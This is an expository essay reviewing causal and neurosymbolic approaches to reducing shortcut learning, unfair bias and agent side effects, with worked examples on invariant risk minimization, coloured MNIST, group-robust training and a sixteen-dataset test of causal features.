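# Causal Models and Symbolic Logic in Neural Networks as a Way to Reduce Bias and Side Effects

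## What the proposal says and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights, which training tunes until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The usual procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error over all the pooled training examples. The network can therefore learn any pattern that lowers this average, even one that doesn't hold outside the training data. Some researchers want to restrict what networks can learn by giving them explicit structure, either a causal model, which states what causes what, or rules written in formal logic. They hope that such networks will make fewer unreliable or unfair decisions, and that agents (programs that choose actions) built on them will do less damage while pursuing their goals.

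Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass, where most cows are photographed, but fail when the cow is on a beach. Classifiers can also make the opposite error and label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. For an agent, the usual example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, according to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

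The cow problem persists in models newer than the classifiers of the 2010s. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that even the best of 15 large vision-language models, networks that answer questions about images in words, often relied on misleading cues. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with kinds of cue they had not been trained on, but somewhat reduced their overall performance. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, but *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) still reports that recognition falls steadily as the background becomes less related to the object. Standard scores can hide this weakness because, as *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, existing tests mostly give totals, which do not separate answers based on the object from answers based on its surroundings.

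### Three meanings of "bias", and what a side effect is

In the cow example, "bias" means a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and to predict pneumonia based on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

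Social bias, by contrast, is a systematic disadvantage that a model's decisions impose on a group of people. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring model that favoured men and face recognition with high error rates for minority groups. The two kinds of bias overlap, but each can occur without the other. Relying on the metal token does not disadvantage any particular group. Conversely, a link between a personal attribute and an outcome may be stable, even causal, and people may still object to a decision that uses it, as Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Position*. A method that removes every unstable correlation can therefore leave discrimination in place, which is why researchers have written separate causal definitions of fairness.

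The neutral, technical sense is inductive bias, meaning all the assumptions that a learning system brings to its data. Geirhos and colleagues show with a toy experiment why every system needs them. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separated the training images equally well. A fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so its design rules out this shortcut. Both networks had the same training images, so the difference came from their architecture. In these terms, the proposal is to add inductive bias in order to reduce the other two kinds of bias.

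A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that was not part of its objective and that people did not want. Amodei and colleagues trace the problem to what the objective leaves out. The designer of a robot that moves a box can add a penalty for breaking a vase, but the robot could also short a socket or damage a wall, and listing every such harm may not be feasible. A robot that optimizes only for moving the box will accept a large disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain in that task. They also expect such disruptions to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room may already reflect what people want.

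They class this as a failure that occurs even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The robot may predict exactly what will happen to the vase, so unlike the cow example, this one involves no mistake about cause and effect.

### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the general form as Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ are the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents" in a diagram of arrows without loops) and the noise terms Uᵢ are independent of each other. The sign := marks a one-way assignment, from the causes and noise to Xᵢ.

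Their example is the correlation between storks and human births across European countries. Economic development might drive both. Let Z measure how rural a country is, X its storks and Y its births, all as deviations from the average, with coefficients invented for the purpose:

Z := U₁
X := 2Z + U₂
Y := 3Z + U₃

Suppose each noise term has mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is then 6 and the variance of X is 5, so someone who only observes countries will predict 6/5 = 1.2 extra units of births for every extra unit of storks. That prediction is sound as long as nobody interferes. Now a government releases storks until X = 2. In the model, this is an intervention that replaces the equation for X with X := 2, so the number of storks no longer depends on the countryside. Because the equation for Y does not contain X, expected births stay at the average. In the notation of Judea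 Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this framework, E[Y | X = 2] is 2.4 while E[Y | do(X = 2)] is 0.

A counterfactual concerns a single case after the fact. For example, if a country has Z = 1, X = 3 and Y = 4, the equations imply that its noise terms U₂ and U₃ both equal 1. To find what its births would have been if it had been only averagely rural, we keep those noise terms, set Z to 0 and recompute, which gives Y = 1. Setting Z to 0 in every country would give an average of 0, but this country's result is higher because it keeps its own noise terms.

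Pearl arranges the three kinds of question on a "ladder of causation". In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a doctor can ask how likely heart failure is given a patient's blood pressure, how that likelihood would change if the patient took up exercise, or whether a patient with heart failure would have avoided it by starting to exercise a year earlier. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, writes the three levels as P(Y | X = x), P(Y | do(X = x)) and P(Y_x | X = x′, Y = y′). The last describes what Y would have been if X had been x, in a case where X was actually x′ and Y was y′.

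Data from a lower level are not generally enough to answer questions from a higher one. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third factor might cause both. All three explanations can produce the same joint distribution of storks and births, so adding more countries would not help distinguish them. An answer is identifiable when data and assumptions together leave only that answer, up to harmless relabelling. Identifiability here would require an experiment, an expert, data from several settings, or further variables and assumptions about the equations.

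Causal models are supposed to make prediction more reliable because causal mechanisms tend to stay the same when other things change. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of altitude A and average temperature T at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, so P(A) differs between them, but the physics that turns altitude into temperature is nearly the same, so P(T | A) carries over. If the same data is factored as P(T) and P(A | T) instead, neither part carries over. Schölkopf and colleagues generalize this into the hypothesis that small distribution shifts (differences between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on) usually change only a few causal mechanisms. A predictor that relies on the unchanged mechanisms should then still work in a new domain, such as a new hospital, region or year. The hypothesis is plausible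 for weather stations, but applying it to pixels requires first finding the variables that the mechanisms connect, which they call a central open problem.

### Logical rules, and where structure can go

A logical rule limits which combinations of outputs a system may give. For example, a driving network might report whether there is a pedestrian ahead and whether the car should brake. The rule "if pedestrian, then brake" forbids one of the four possible combinations, a pedestrian without braking. Rules can also apply to every object of a kind. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) gives the example that if one object is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, then the first is larger than the third. Someone who has that rule in symbolic form can apply it to towers of blocks taller than any in the training images. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with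 this kind of reasoning.

Designers can put causal or logical structure into the training objective by adding a penalty to the ordinary error for each breach of the rule or causal assumption. Suppose the driving network gives a probability of 0.9 to a pedestrian and 0.3 to braking. If the two are independent, the rule fails with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and a common form of penalty, −ln(1 − 0.63), is about 0.99. Raising the braking probability to 0.95 cuts the penalty to about 0.05. Lowering the pedestrian probability to 0.1 instead cuts it to about 0.07, but the network then satisfies the rule by no longer detecting the pedestrian. Researchers call a more general form of this failure a reasoning shortcut.

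Structure can also be built into the architecture, as it is in a modest way in the convolutional network from the stars-and-moons experiment. More ambitious designs give a network separate modules for separate mechanisms, or translate a set of rules into its connections and starting weights. An architecture can make a shortcut impossible, while a penalty only discourages it. But this depends on what training can still change. D'Avila Garcez wants data to be able to revise the rules he builds in, so the trained network isn't guaranteed to follow them.

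Designers can also leave the finished network unchanged and put the structure around it. A proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs, can check a language model's output. For an agent, a shield can block or reweight actions so that they satisfy a formal safety rule. This option suits networks that are too expensive to retrain. Its weakness is that the outer component relies on the network or another sensor for information about the world. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian, the shield may let the car drive on because the available data show no rule violation.

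### Four premises

Reduced to its parts, the proposal makes four claims:

1. The harms come from using the wrong dependencies, such as the one between grass and cows.
2. Correct structure excludes those dependencies.
3. The variables in the structure mean what their names say.
4. Designers can join the structure to deep learning at an acceptable cost in data, labour, computing and accuracy.

The claim about wrong dependencies fits the cow example much better than the vase example. A causal model is relevant to side effects only if it helps with the objective, for instance by separating the changes an agent caused from those that would have happened anyway. Amodei and colleagues already considered a version of this counterfactual comparison, in which designers compare the agent's future with the one that would follow if it stood still.

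Binkyte and colleagues use a simulation to support the claim that correct structure excludes bad dependencies. They generated artificial hospital data in which a patient's age affects readmission in three ways: through laboratory results, which they treat as legitimate; through type of insurance, which they treat as an unfair stand-in for age; and directly, which they also rule out. Each hospital's data also contains recording artefacts that help prediction only at that hospital. Of the five methods they compared, the one that used the causal graph to discard inadmissible and non-causal variables came out best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with only partial causal knowledge, trained on data from many hospitals, did better at a hospital that neither method had been trained on. They call the simulation a stylized proof of concept, and this caution is warranted because they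 generated the data from the same graph that they gave to the graph-based method. In a real hospital, someone would have to know the graph, and Binkyte and colleagues warn that a wrong one can enforce the wrong invariances, making a model ignore information it should use.

Advocates of these methods acknowledge practical difficulties. Binkyte and colleagues say that explicit causal methods scale poorly as the number of variables and hidden common causes grows, and that the data they most want, from interventions, are scarce and expensive. In the logical tradition, d'Avila Garcez says the main bottleneck is extracting readable rules from a trained network, and thinks this may be impossible for an entire large language model.

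### Who holds the view, and who rejects it

The causal version goes back mainly to Pearl, who published a book on probabilistic reasoning in 1988, *Causality* in 2000 and the popular *The Book of Why* in 2018 (UCLA Samueli, *Judea Pearl*). In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said he expected causal reasoning to give machines human-level intelligence. *The Book of Why* put existing machine learning on the lowest rung of the ladder.

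Language models led Pearl to revise part of this view. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he told his co-author, Mackenzie (2023), that the ladder's restrictions no longer held, because text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner facing a firing squad would have lived if one of the two riflemen had held his fire, and with some prompting it gave an answer that he graded A+. He still denied that the program had a causal model, because he said it would need prompting from scratch for a problem of the same form about inoculations. By February 2026, according to a social-media post reproduced in *Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026), he was arguing that language models never see hospitals' raw data on treatments, only what doctors wrote about them, and that no amount of scaling will turn them into general intelligence. A participant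 in the discussion *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* disputed this kind of argument, saying that a model that imitates people learns their decision-making along with their knowledge, and so can show causal reasoning without having experimented. Pearl's claim about inoculations can at least be tested, though it concerned the ChatGPT of 2023.

Schölkopf and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, propose a version for engineers, in which networks would discover the causal variables from raw input. Older work took these variables as given. Schölkopf also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Binkyte and colleagues, who argue that causality becomes necessary when a system must be accurate, fair, robust and private at once, though statistical methods may be enough for one goal at a time. They count training on varied environments, or on pairs of texts that differ only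 in "he" and "she", as "implicit" causal structure, and they say large general-purpose models depend mostly on this kind. Including these methods is realistic, but it makes the proposal less distinct, because someone who trusts ordinary training on better-chosen data could accept most of it.

Fokoué takes the strongest position. His preprint presents a theorem that any learner with a guarantee of working in new environments must encode causal structure. The result depends largely on its definitions. In the proof, a feature whose relation to the label never changes counts as causal for that reason alone, so it follows almost immediately that the remaining features fail in some environment. He also holds that systems trained only on observational data, including nearly all language models, are provably confined to the bottom rung, which is close to the claim Pearl gave up in 2023.

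The logical version is older than the split between neural networks and symbolic AI. D'Avila Garcez traces it to the 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve activity as a logical calculus. The two fields separated after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and rule-based expert systems succeeded in the 1980s. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2020 that robust AI needs hybrid architectures, rich prior knowledge and sophisticated techniques for reasoning. D'Avila Garcez wants developers to repeatedly extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about them and put them back. He lists fairness through requirements written in logic among the results the field must deliver, but his article reports no measurement of it. He also declares that the "scale is all you need" approach has failed because larger language models did not bring the artificial general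 intelligence that people had hoped for. Separately, he complains that language models still invent facts three years after ChatGPT, but neither point settles whether larger models make fewer such errors.

Proponents of causal models and symbolic logic do not fully accept each other's methods either. Binkyte and colleagues object that symbolic systems model static relationships and cannot capture how a change in one variable affects others. Pearl makes a similar objection, and d'Avila Garcez replies that once a rule has been extracted from a network, an expert can ask what would happen if part of the rule were false. He concedes that the answer describes the network and not the world.

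A rival view to both holds that general methods will succeed without built-in structure. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), made the best-known case for it in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision kept building in human knowledge and gained a little, but that search and learning on ever larger computers then outperformed their methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks soon replied with *A Better Lesson*, which *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models* (2024) dates to 19 March 2019. In 2026, Binkyte and colleagues still described scaling as the dominant alternative to their position.

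Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that larger datasets do not remove shortcuts, because systematic links such as the one between cows and grass persist in big collections, and that data cannot replace assumptions. This is a stronger objection to collecting more of the same photographs than to Sutton's position, because his general methods include agents that act and observe the results, and so collect data on interventions without anyone drawing a causal graph. Pearl put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" of his ladder. He told Mackenzie that a chess program trained this way can learn that one move wins more often than another, but can infer nothing about a third move it has never tried, or about the effect of doing two things together when it has only done each alone.

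## Invariant risk minimization and the coloured-digit test

If causal mechanisms stay the same while other things change, comparing domains should help to find them. A link between an image feature and pneumonia is more likely to be causal if it holds at every hospital than if it differs between hospitals. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. They assumed that one structural causal model generates all the data, and that the domains differ through interventions on anything except the equation for the target variable. The procedure takes subsets of the measured variables, fits a separate regression for the target in every domain, and checks whether the residuals (prediction errors) have the same distribution in all of them. The target's direct causes should pass this check, but an effect of the target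 often fails because interventions can change how it depends on the target.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wanted something similar for neural networks. The older procedure fits linear models, and its cost grows exponentially, since 20 variables already have more than a million subsets. It also needs measured variables that could plausibly cause one another, which pixels do not. A further difficulty appears in a small example where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

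X₁ := noise with variance σ²
Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

Let σ² be 10 in one domain and 20 in another. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91 when σ² is 10, but 0.05 and 0.95 when it is 20. The best prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both domains, so only the cause gives a stable rule. However, the variance of the residual Y − X₁ equals σ² and so differs between the domains, which means a check that compares residuals across domains would reject the correct answer.

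Invariant risk minimization (IRM) only requires the best prediction rule to be the same in every domain; the size of the errors may vary. On simulated data with ten-dimensional versions of X₁ and X₂, IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than empirical risk minimization (ERM) or invariant causal prediction, and invariant causal prediction rejected most variables as causes. Other researchers have separately tested, on tabular data, whether real causes predict better than other variables in new places.

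### One classifier for every domain

IRM divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Write Rₑ for the average error in domain e, and w∘Φ for applying Φ and then w. The objective is then:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
provided that, in every training domain e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

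The problem has two levels because each condition contains its own minimization. Every time training adjusted Φ, it would have to find the best classifier for each domain again.

For the usual measures of error, the best classifier outputs the expected label given the features, E[Y | Φ(X)]. One classifier can therefore be best in all domains only if this expectation is the same in all of them. If Φ keeps a feature whose relation to the label varies, the best classifier differs between domains, so training has to remove the feature from Φ, even though keeping it would lower the average error.

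To make the problem practical, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at the number 1, so that Φ itself outputs the prediction, and replace the condition with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

The derivative measures how multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would change the error in domain e. If it is zero in every domain, rescaling the outputs would not reduce the error in any of them. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and with λ = 0 the method is ordinary ERM. Standard deep-learning software can compute the derivative easily. The method needs a domain label for each image but no causal graph. Arjovsky and colleagues also suggest treating groups of people as domains, so that the best rule for judging people with similar relevant features would be the same for every group.

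### The coloured digits

The main test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The test gives the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flips a quarter of the labels at random, so recognising every digit correctly predicts the label only 75% of the time. It then colours each image red or green. Colour agrees with the label after flipping 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

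In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%. When the two conflict, colour is correct in 65% of cases, so a network that minimizes the average error relies on colour. In the test domain, colour predicts the label correctly 10% of the time.

Invariance rules out colour because the best output for a predictor that uses only colour differs between the two training domains. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the error is half the squared difference between output and label, the best output for a feature that agrees with the label with probability p is ±(2p − 1). For colour, this is ±0.8 in the 90% domain and ±0.6 in the 80% domain. A compromise of ±0.7 has a total error of 0.51 over the two domains and a total penalty of 0.0098. A predictor that uses only shape outputs ±0.5, which is optimal in both domains, so it has no penalty, but its total error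 is 0.75. ERM selects the colour predictor because its error is lower, while IRM selects the shape predictor once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 24.5. Always outputting 0 also incurs no penalty, but its total error is 1.

Colour and shape together do not satisfy the condition either. When they conflict, colour is right 75% of the time in one training domain and 57% in the other, so a network should follow colour in both domains but with different confidence. IRM depends on such differences between domains in how well a feature predicts the label. If colour had agreed with the label equally often in both training domains, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it.

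Over ten runs, ERM averaged 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. IRM averaged 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that could not use colour, because it was trained by ERM on greyscale copies of the images, reached 73.0% in the test domain.

The way Arjovsky and colleagues chose their settings makes these figures less impressive. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that they tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test domains, but picked the settings for ERM arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings for both methods. IRM still had clearly lower test error overall, but the network with the best value of the training objective did worse than always answering 0. IRM's advantage is therefore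 hard to obtain without data from the test domain.

*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an undated code repository, reports similar trouble. Its results came close to the published accuracies after many settings and tricks were tried, but training could be unstable depending on the random seed. When the penalty was too heavy, the network gave the same answer for every image and its accuracy stayed at 50%.

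The flipped labels also matter because, without them, shape would predict the label perfectly and a network could reach zero error without using colour. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that ERM can find an invariant predictor when one with no errors exists, given data from many domains. With little data, though, a network may rely on a spurious cue even when a perfect one is available. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network on 800 images to tell dark squares from bright ones. The brightness of the square determined the class exactly, while the brightness of the background agreed with the class 98% of the time. The network still learned to use the background, memorized the few exceptions, and scored 1.8% on the worst-affected group of test images.

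### How many domains are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance in the training domains carries over to all other domains when the representation is linear and there are enough sufficiently different training domains. The number required grows with the size of the representation. They called this requirement pessimistic because two domains had been enough in the coloured-digit test. They could not prove a non-linear version of the result.

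*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that the IRM objective itself can fail, even with unlimited data. In the paper's model, each image is a mixture of invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and "environmental" features, whose relation to it varies by domain. If the mixing is linear, IRM's optimal solution uses only invariant features when there are more training domains than environmental features. With an equal number of domains or fewer, it relies on environmental features.

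For example, suppose photographs of cows and camels are scored on two environmental features, grass and sky, with the same noise everywhere. In one country cows average 2 for grass and 1 for sky, in another they average 1 and 2, and the camel averages are the negatives of these. Each score's average changes between countries, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both. The same classifier based on the sum is therefore optimal in both countries, although the sum measures only the background. A third country where cows average 1 and 0 would expose the problem, because no weighting of grass and sky gives the same average in all three countries unless both weights are zero.

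The coloured digits have one spurious feature and two training domains, so they fall roughly on the favourable side of this limit. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as photographs to have far more environmental features than domains.

Their result for non-linear mixing is worse. They construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features in regions around the training domains, which contain almost every training image, and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so with realistic amounts of data it would be almost impossible to distinguish from the correct solution. In a test domain far enough from the training domains, nearly all images fall outside these regions, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, it misclassifies more than about 97% of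 images.

This proves that the objective allows such a predictor, but not that training will find it. It still undermines the reason for using IRM, because a low penalty is no longer evidence that a network will work in new domains. More domains would help if they covered most of the possible conditions, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ERM would then do just as well. They extend these results to several variants of IRM, including one that penalizes differences in error between domains.

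### What the penalty fails to detect

Kamath and colleagues found a separate fault in the practical version by changing the coloured-digit problem. In their version, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training domains, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The original two-level objective produces a predictor that outputs ±0.8 based on shape alone. The penalty version, even with unlimited data and an infinitely large λ, produces one that outputs ±0.96 when shape and colour agree and ±0.29 when they conflict. ERM gives ±0.94 and ±0.45, so the penalty makes the predictor depend more on colour than ERM does.

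The derivative measures only how the error changes when all outputs are multiplied by the same number. When shape and colour agree, the predictor outputs 0.96, which is slightly too high because the correct output is 0.95 in the 80% domain and 0.93 in the 75% domain. When they conflict, it outputs 0.29, which is too low because the correct outputs are 0.38 and 0.50. Scaling the outputs up or down would therefore improve one kind of case and worsen the other. These effects cancel exactly in both domains, so the penalty is zero although the predictor still uses colour.

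In a test domain where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, the error is 0.38 for the penalty version, 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the original objective. Adding training domains does not help if colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. All three predictors choose a class by shape, so they differ in confidence but not in accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits coloured in these proportions, IRM and ERM had about the same test error.

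Even the two-level objective can choose badly, because several predictors may be invariant and the one with the lowest training error may do worse in other domains. The objective is also very sensitive to sampling variation. Suppose shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, but the figures in three samples are 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%. Taken literally, the invariance condition then rules out shape as well as colour, leaving only a predictor that always gives the same answer. In practice, λ has to be large enough to discourage the use of colour but small enough to tolerate these sampling differences, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

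Guo, Zhang and colleagues write in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance can fall dramatically when the spurious features are strongly linked to the label. ERM is also most likely to go wrong in those cases.

### Ordinary training as the competitor

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, later built DomainBed, a benchmark that compares methods for unseen domains. According to Kamath and colleagues, DomainBed showed that ERM performed as well as the best specialized methods with current networks and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Delzer and Bender cite several later benchmarks with mixed results, and in some of these ERM also matched or beat its competitors.

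Arjovsky and colleagues had offered a possible explanation in 2019. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the relation between image and label is often stable and ERM has a good chance of learning it. They expected invariance to be more useful when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

A model trained with ERM can do as well as other methods on average and still fail badly on cows at the beach, so DomainBed does not show that ERM avoids shortcuts. Researchers who study this failure usually group the data by label and shortcut, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and measure accuracy in each group.

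Group-robust training, usually called Group DRO, tries to minimize the error of whichever of these groups does worst, whereas ERM minimizes the average error over all images. The standard algorithm updates the network on all groups at each step but gives more weight to those with high errors. It needs a group label for every training image. It also needs strong limits on the network's weights, because a large network can otherwise memorize the few cows on sand and still rely on grass.

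Retraining the last layer, also known as deep feature reweighting, is simpler. A developer trains a network by ERM, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. On the coloured digits, such a set would contain as many red as green images for each label, so colour would predict the label correctly only half the time and shape would be the only useful cue. The method assumes that the network has already learned to detect shape through ERM but gives colour too much weight. If so, the network doesn't need the kind of new representation that IRM is meant to produce.

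### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender tested both methods on artificial squares, photographs of faces, microscope images of breast-cancer tissue from two hospitals, and images of ovarian follicles. Each task except the follicles had 1,000 images for training and tuning. A shortcut in these tasks left the rarest groups with only 8 images for training and 2 for tuning. Delzer and Bender also tested three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. Two of these, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalizes the network for being sensitive to it.

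The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates altered images that change the network's answer. A teacher checks whether the true class has also changed. If only the shortcut has changed, the altered image keeps its original label and is added to the training data. The table shows each method's average result across the nine versions of the tasks.

| Method | Mean accuracy over groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
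|---|---|---|
| ERM, uncorrected | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

All five methods improve on ERM on average without a causal graph, but their ranking is less certain. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start. For last-layer retraining they reused training images, usually 32, whereas its inventors recommend new ones. On the follicles, where they had 372 images for this step, last-layer retraining reached 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, and its teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, a resource the other methods did not have. In one version of the cancer task, CFKD did not improve mean accuracy, while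 last-layer retraining raised it from 75.4% to 81.8%.

The methods also depend on someone recognizing the shortcut. Group DRO, last-layer retraining and both versions of ClArC need labels for it, and the teacher in CFKD has to know which changes matter. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each decision, but in four of the nine versions the resulting labels were too poor to use. Knowing that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow is causal knowledge, even if nobody draws a causal graph. IRM was attractive because it was meant to discover this from domain labels alone.

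Delzer and Bender describe IRM as one of the main approaches to spurious correlations but did not test it, choosing Group DRO and last-layer retraining as their established baselines. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the idea to data without labels. In his 2026 preprint, Fokoué still recommends IRM for medical images and states that it recovers the causal features if the domains are diverse enough. For the proof he cites Arjovsky and colleagues, but their guarantee covers only linear representations, and networks that read X-rays are non-linear. The two hospitals in his example differ in image resolution and patient age. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, two domains would be too few to rule out two such features even in the linear case.

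## Do causal features predict better in new places? A test on sixteen datasets

IRM has to find stable features inside an image, but survey answers and medical records come as tables with named columns, such as age or income. A researcher can therefore pick out the columns that cause the outcome and test whether a model using only those columns predicts better in new domains. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran this test on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. On every task, models using all the columns predicted at least as well in new domains as models using only the causal ones.

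### A guarantee about the worst case

The theory behind their test makes two assumptions. The table must contain all direct causes of the outcome Y and, as in invariant causal prediction, domains may differ only through interventions on the features. Under these assumptions, the predictor that uses the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error:

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ ℓ(Y, f_θ(X)) ]

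θ stands for the predictor's coefficients and ℓ for the measure of error. Q ranges over every distribution that interventions on the features can produce, however extreme, and sup denotes the largest error across these distributions.

The guarantee does not cover ordinary cases, as a small example with invented numbers illustrates. Let X₁ be a risk factor for a disease, Y the severity of the disease and X₂ a blood test that reflects the severity, with independent noise terms of variance 1:

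X₁ := U₁
Y := X₁ + U₂
X₂ := Y + U₃

The best prediction from the cause alone is X₁ itself, with a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both features is their average, with an error of 0.5. Suppose the blood-test machine at a new hospital reads *a* units too high. The error of the causal predictor stays at 1, while the error of the two-feature predictor becomes 0.5 + a²/4. If the machine is one unit off, the two-feature predictor still has the lower error, at 0.75. The errors are equal at about 1.41 units, and at four units the two-feature predictor has an error of 4.5.

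In the theory, *a* can be as large as one likes, so the worst case always favours the causal predictor. Nastl and Hardt ran similar simulations and also found that causal features do best only when the shift is strong. Which predictor does better in practice therefore depends on how large real shifts are, which we can learn only from data.

### How they sorted the features

Nastl and Hardt took 14 of their 16 tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of tables with natural differences between domains, and two from earlier work. They consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner to decide how each feature relates to the outcome. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. Their larger "arguably causal" set adds features that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it, and features with a plausible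 but uncertain effect on it. They called a feature anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

In the diabetes task, a model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. Of the 25 features, four are causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set has 17 features, which are these four plus 13 others, such as obesity, diet and exercise. Obesity is only arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. Six features are anti-causal, including high blood pressure, strokes and health insurance, which people with diabetes have a reason to buy because of treatment costs. The other two features are in neither the arguably causal nor the anti-causal set.

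The theory requires a set that includes every direct cause, and the causal set is often too small for that. In two tasks on intensive-care patients, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal, while 1,445 were arguably causal. The arguably causal set is therefore a fairer test of the theory, although Nastl and Hardt describe both sets as approximations.

For each set, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for robustness, including Group DRO. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, they also trained IRM and four other causal methods. They ran 50 trials per method to find good settings and selected models by accuracy on validation data from the training domains. The main results are based on about 42,000 trained models.

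### What they found

Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new domain in all 16 tasks, up to error bars. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the causal set in every task. The size of the differences varied widely. In the diabetes task, all the results in the new domain were within about one percentage point of each other, even when we include a model that predicts the same answer for everyone. In the income task, they spread over roughly 20 points. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

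Nastl and Hardt also measured the shift gap, which is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domains. A model that is right 87% of the time in training domains and 83% in a new one has a shift gap of −4 points. One might expect predictors that use only causal features to do better on this measure even when they are less accurate. In the blood-test example, a machine that is one unit off raises the error of the two-feature predictor from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves the causal predictor's error unchanged.

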